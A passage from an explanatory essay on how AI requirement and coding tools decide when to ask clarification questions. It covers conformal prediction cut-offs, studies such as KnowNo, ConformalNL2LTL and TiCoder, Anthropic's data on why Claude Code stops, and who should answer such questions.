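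Some benchmarks cannot measure false alarms. Every task in ClarifyCodeBench, for example, lacks some information, so none tests whether a model leaves a clear description alone. Fang and colleagues' score for the number of rounds, Optimal Round Adherence, also penalizes a model equally for one round too many and one too few. Under the decision rule, these errors would be equally bad only if a missed question did about as much harm as an unnecessary one, but for the dialysis machine a missed question does far more harm.

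### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

The engineer also has to decide how rare a second reading must be before the tool ignores it. Kiro uses adjustable thresholds on entropy, but its maker does not explain how to choose them. Conformal prediction chooses a cut-off from labeled examples. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Collect N requirements for which someone has recorded the correct reading.
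2. Have the model generate readings for each requirement and note the share of samples, or the probability, that it gives the correct one. The score is 1 minus that share, so a high score means that the model considered the correct reading unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new requirement, keep every reading whose share is at least 1 − q.
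5. Use the reading if only one remains, and ask if more than one remains.

With 99 labeled requirements and an error rate of 10 percent, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.75, the tool keeps every reading that appears in at least 25 percent of samples. If six of ten samples count emails by the clock hour and four count them over the past 60 minutes, the tool keeps both readings and asks the user. If the split is nine to one, it keeps only the clock hour and uses it without asking.

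If the new requirement comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. That score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than q, in which case the tool keeps the correct reading. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A poor model gives the correct reading a small share of its samples, which raises q, so the tool keeps more readings and asks more questions.

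The guarantee holds only on average over all requirements. A tool can meet a 90 percent target by being right about nearly all the easy requirements and wrong about most of the difficult ones, which may be the ones that matter for safety. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, but the decision rule weights them by their loss. An engineer can partly correct for this by calibrating safety-critical requirements separately, with a lower ε, but each group then needs its own labeled examples.

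With N example requirements whose meaning is known, the method can support an error rate ε below 1/(N + 1) only by keeping every possible reading. A target of one error in 1,000 therefore needs at least 999 examples, far more than the 200-requirement document could supply.

### How often calibrated systems ask

Conformal prediction entered this field through robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a method for robots that receive instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is both a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then applies the procedure above to the model's probabilities for the five options.

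A system can meet its error target and still ask for help almost every time. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the language model knew only some of them. With a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot succeeded in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent without help. It asked for help in 58 percent of steps and 92 percent of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, it asked in 67 percent of cases. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favored certain answer letters regardless of content, the method still met its target in planning but asked in 86 percent of cases. Many of the scenarios were ambiguous by design and the models are now old, so these rates do not predict how often a current system would ask.

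*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions by consulting a second model before the user. The system translates robot instructions into linear temporal logic one piece at a time, where a piece is an operator, a bracket or a basic statement such as "the robot picks up box 1". GPT-4o proposes each piece ten times. If more than one candidate remains after the conformal cut-off, DeepSeek-V3 does the same, and the system keeps only the candidates that both models support. The user has to choose only if several remain.

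| Target success rate | Success, two models | Formulas that needed the user | Success, one model | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The second model replaced most of the questions with little or no loss of accuracy. Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent proposal, without any help, gave a success rate of 87.4 percent on a similar set of instructions. Each success rate comes from ten rounds of 20 test instructions, so the differences between the two versions are only one or two formulas. Several of the rates cannot result from exactly 200 tests, which suggests that the number of tests varied.

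Asking the user fewer questions can require more computing. The formula for "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" has 12 pieces, counting the end marker, so ten proposals per piece take 120 model calls before the second model runs. In the version with one model and a 95 percent target, reducing the proposals from ten to five raised the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 30 to 58 percent. With fewer samples, the frequencies are a rougher measure of the model's confidence, and the cut-off has to be more lenient.

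To answer the questions, the user also has to know what "eventually" and "until" mean in temporal logic, because they are choosing the next piece of a half-finished formula. An operator without that training would need questions in ordinary language, which Sundarsingh and colleagues did not test.

### When the guarantee fails

The rank argument holds only if new requirements resemble the labeled ones. To test a case where they don't, Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery tasks, then gave it instructions about communication, conversations with people and exploration. At targets of 95, 97 and 99 percent, it succeeded in only 79.5, 80.5 and 84.5 percent of cases. The user had to help with 3.5 to 6 percent of formulas. At the 95 percent target, the error rate rose from about 6 to about 20 percent, while the share of formulas with a question rose by only 3.5 points because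 both models were often confident and wrong.

A second kind of shift, which matters more for ambiguity, occurs when the person who labels the examples reads ambiguous instructions differently from the person who later uses the system. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold in that case. One test instruction tells the robot to stay out of region 5 until it has reached street 4, "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". This could mean that the delivery may start at any time, or only after the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading as correct and counted the second as an error.

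Conformal prediction is limited as a detector of ambiguity because it depends on who labels the examples. Suppose the engineer who labels them always takes "an hour" to mean the clock hour, as the model usually does. The readings labelled correct then get high shares, so the cut-off becomes strict and the tool stops asking about hours. An operator who means the past 60 minutes will never be asked, even though the tool meets its target on the engineer's examples. The people whose requirements the tool will handle should therefore label the examples, each recording what they meant.

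Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to collect such labels for 400 single-step scenarios, roughly 14 seconds each, and about four hours for multi-step ones, roughly 36 seconds each. They knew the intended meaning because they had defined the scenarios themselves. For real requirements, someone would have to find the author and ask, which is the work the method is supposed to reduce.

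The guarantee of success also holds only if the user never errs, which Ren and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the tool keeps the correct reading in 95 percent of cases but asks every time, and the user chooses correctly 88.5 percent of the time, the success rate is about 84 percent.

### Withholding a formula instead of asking

A set of readings that includes the correct one is of limited use to a program that needs a single formula. Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate the decision to accept or withhold the model's formula instead. Their score combines disagreement among five samples with a comparison of the original instruction and a back-translation.

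A cut-off designed for sets works badly for this purpose. It has to accept nearly every formula, including most of the wrong ones, to keep the correct formula in 95 percent of cases. On the easiest group of instructions, where 42 percent of translations were wrong, it accepted wrong formulas for 35 percent of all instructions. Wang and colleagues instead count how many errors each possible cut-off would have accepted among the labeled examples. With 200 examples and an error budget of 10 percent, they choose the most lenient cut-off that accepts no more than 19 wrong formulas. This kept accepted errors close to or below the budget at every level of difficulty, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

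The budget limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, not of accepted formulas. With signal temporal logic and a budget of 10 percent, the method accepted only 34.7 percent of formulas. If it used the whole budget, about 10 of every 35 accepted formulas, or almost 30 percent, would be wrong. An engineer could misread "10 percent risk" as the chance that an accepted formula is wrong. With linear temporal logic, where at least half of the translations were wrong, the method withheld every formula.

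The average can also hide poor calibration. In a separate test with a fixed cut-off, accepted errors exceeded the 10 percent budget at two of the three difficulty levels (12.5 and 13.7 percent), even though the examples and test instructions came from the same level. When they came from different levels, accepted errors rose to as much as 15.1 percent. A filter that withholds unusual instructions lowered accepted errors from 12.3 to 7.6 percent for one combination of levels, but had no effect on the combination that reached 15.1 percent.

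Withholding a formula still leaves someone to rewrite the requirement or write the formula by hand. It suits cases where there is no good question to ask, for example because all five samples differ.

### Time and mental effort

Asking may save effort if the user would otherwise have to check the result. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder, a coding assistant that asks about concrete cases before it shows any code. TiCoder might ask whether a function that should recognize lowercase words joined by an underscore should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user answers yes, no or "undefined", and in one version can also supply the correct output. Like ARTEMIS, TiCoder picks the case that splits its candidates most evenly.

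In one study, fifteen programmers used two versions of TiCoder and an ordinary assistant that shows code suggestions directly. With TiCoder, they were significantly more likely to judge correctly whether the generated code was right, and they reported significantly less mental effort. The study also recorded time, but its summary of results includes no time savings.

These results support asking about concrete cases, but the sample is small and the participants rated their own effort. More importantly, the alternative was reading several programs to look for bugs. A question about 12 emails may be a relief to an operator who would otherwise have to check a temporal formula, but an operator who would have accepted the formula unread sees only extra work, even though that operator may need the question most.

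Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated the user with a program that knew the reference solution. Within five questions, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points on average across four models and two sets of problems. As with Socrates and ARTEMIS, this result assumes a user who never makes a mistake.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions.

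Only some of these stops concern unclear wording. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

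The 13 percent is a share of stops, not of tasks, so it does not measure how often users face a clarification question. A choice between approaches can also involve an ambiguity, if the approaches follow from different readings of the request. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). The agent could probably have asked first in some of these cases, but the data do not separate them from the rest.

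Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The analysis does not measure whether the answers changed the result or how much time they took. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy restrictions.

According to the report, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy rather than neglect, because experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. That is plausible, but the increase could also reflect habituation, since people tired of approval requests would switch them off too.

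Coding agents can often guess without much harm. According to Anthropic, only 0.8 percent of agent actions through its API appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a user can easily undo an action, L is small and few questions are worth asking. But a safety requirement governs every later action, so a wrong reading of "within an hour" affects every email the agent sends until someone notices.

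### Asking at review or during operation

Kiro asks its questions together while the user reviews the requirements, before any design or code exists. This interrupts the user once instead of many times, and one answer can settle several requirements. For example, the two email requirements, on when the agent must ask and when it must not, both depend on the meaning of "within an hour". An operator who sees them together can give one answer for both, but might give contradictory answers if asked about them separately on different days.

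A batch can also become long because Kiro asks about more than ambiguity. To avoid questions about impossible situations, it tries to add unstated background facts to the formal model, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Kiro's maker considers better domain models the main opportunity for improvement. If a batch is still too long, the engineer can sort the questions by p × f × L, so that the most important ones come while the user is still attentive, and stop when the value no longer justifies the user's time. After each answer, the tool should remove the questions it has settled.

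Asking during operation lets the agent ask about a real case, such as having sent 12 emails in the past 60 minutes, six of them since the start of the clock hour. If the agent rarely sends more than a few emails, the question may never come up. But the operator may be busy or asleep, and then the agent has to wait or act on a guess. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs last over 45 minutes, and by then the user has probably turned to something else.

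When an engineer wants to verify a requirement, it is better to ask clarification questions during review, because a proof needs a settled formula. If an answer given during operation changes the formula, the engineer has to repeat the proof. Questions during operation suit low-stakes requirements and cases nobody anticipated.

### Who should answer

The value of f in all the rules and guarantees above depends on who answers. A user who did not write the requirement has to guess what someone else meant, and with two plausible readings the guess may be right only half the time. Guessing also does harm that leaving the question open does not, because it makes the requirement look settled.

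The question should go to someone who knows the intended meaning or has the authority to decide it. For the mailbox, this is the operator who wrote the rule. For the dialysis machine, it is a clinical specialist or the manufacturer's safety engineer, not the programmer running the tool. For a contract, one party's answer does not bind the other, so both have to agree on the new wording. For a law or regulation, even the drafter's recollection may not settle the meaning, so the engineer may need a legal opinion or guidance from the regulator.

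Every question should therefore allow the answer "I don't know", and when someone gives that answer, the tool should pass the question on instead of pressing for a choice. It should also record who answered and whether that person was reporting what the author meant or making a new decision. If the author can't be reached, whoever is responsible for the consequences can decide, and later readers will know from the record who made the choice.
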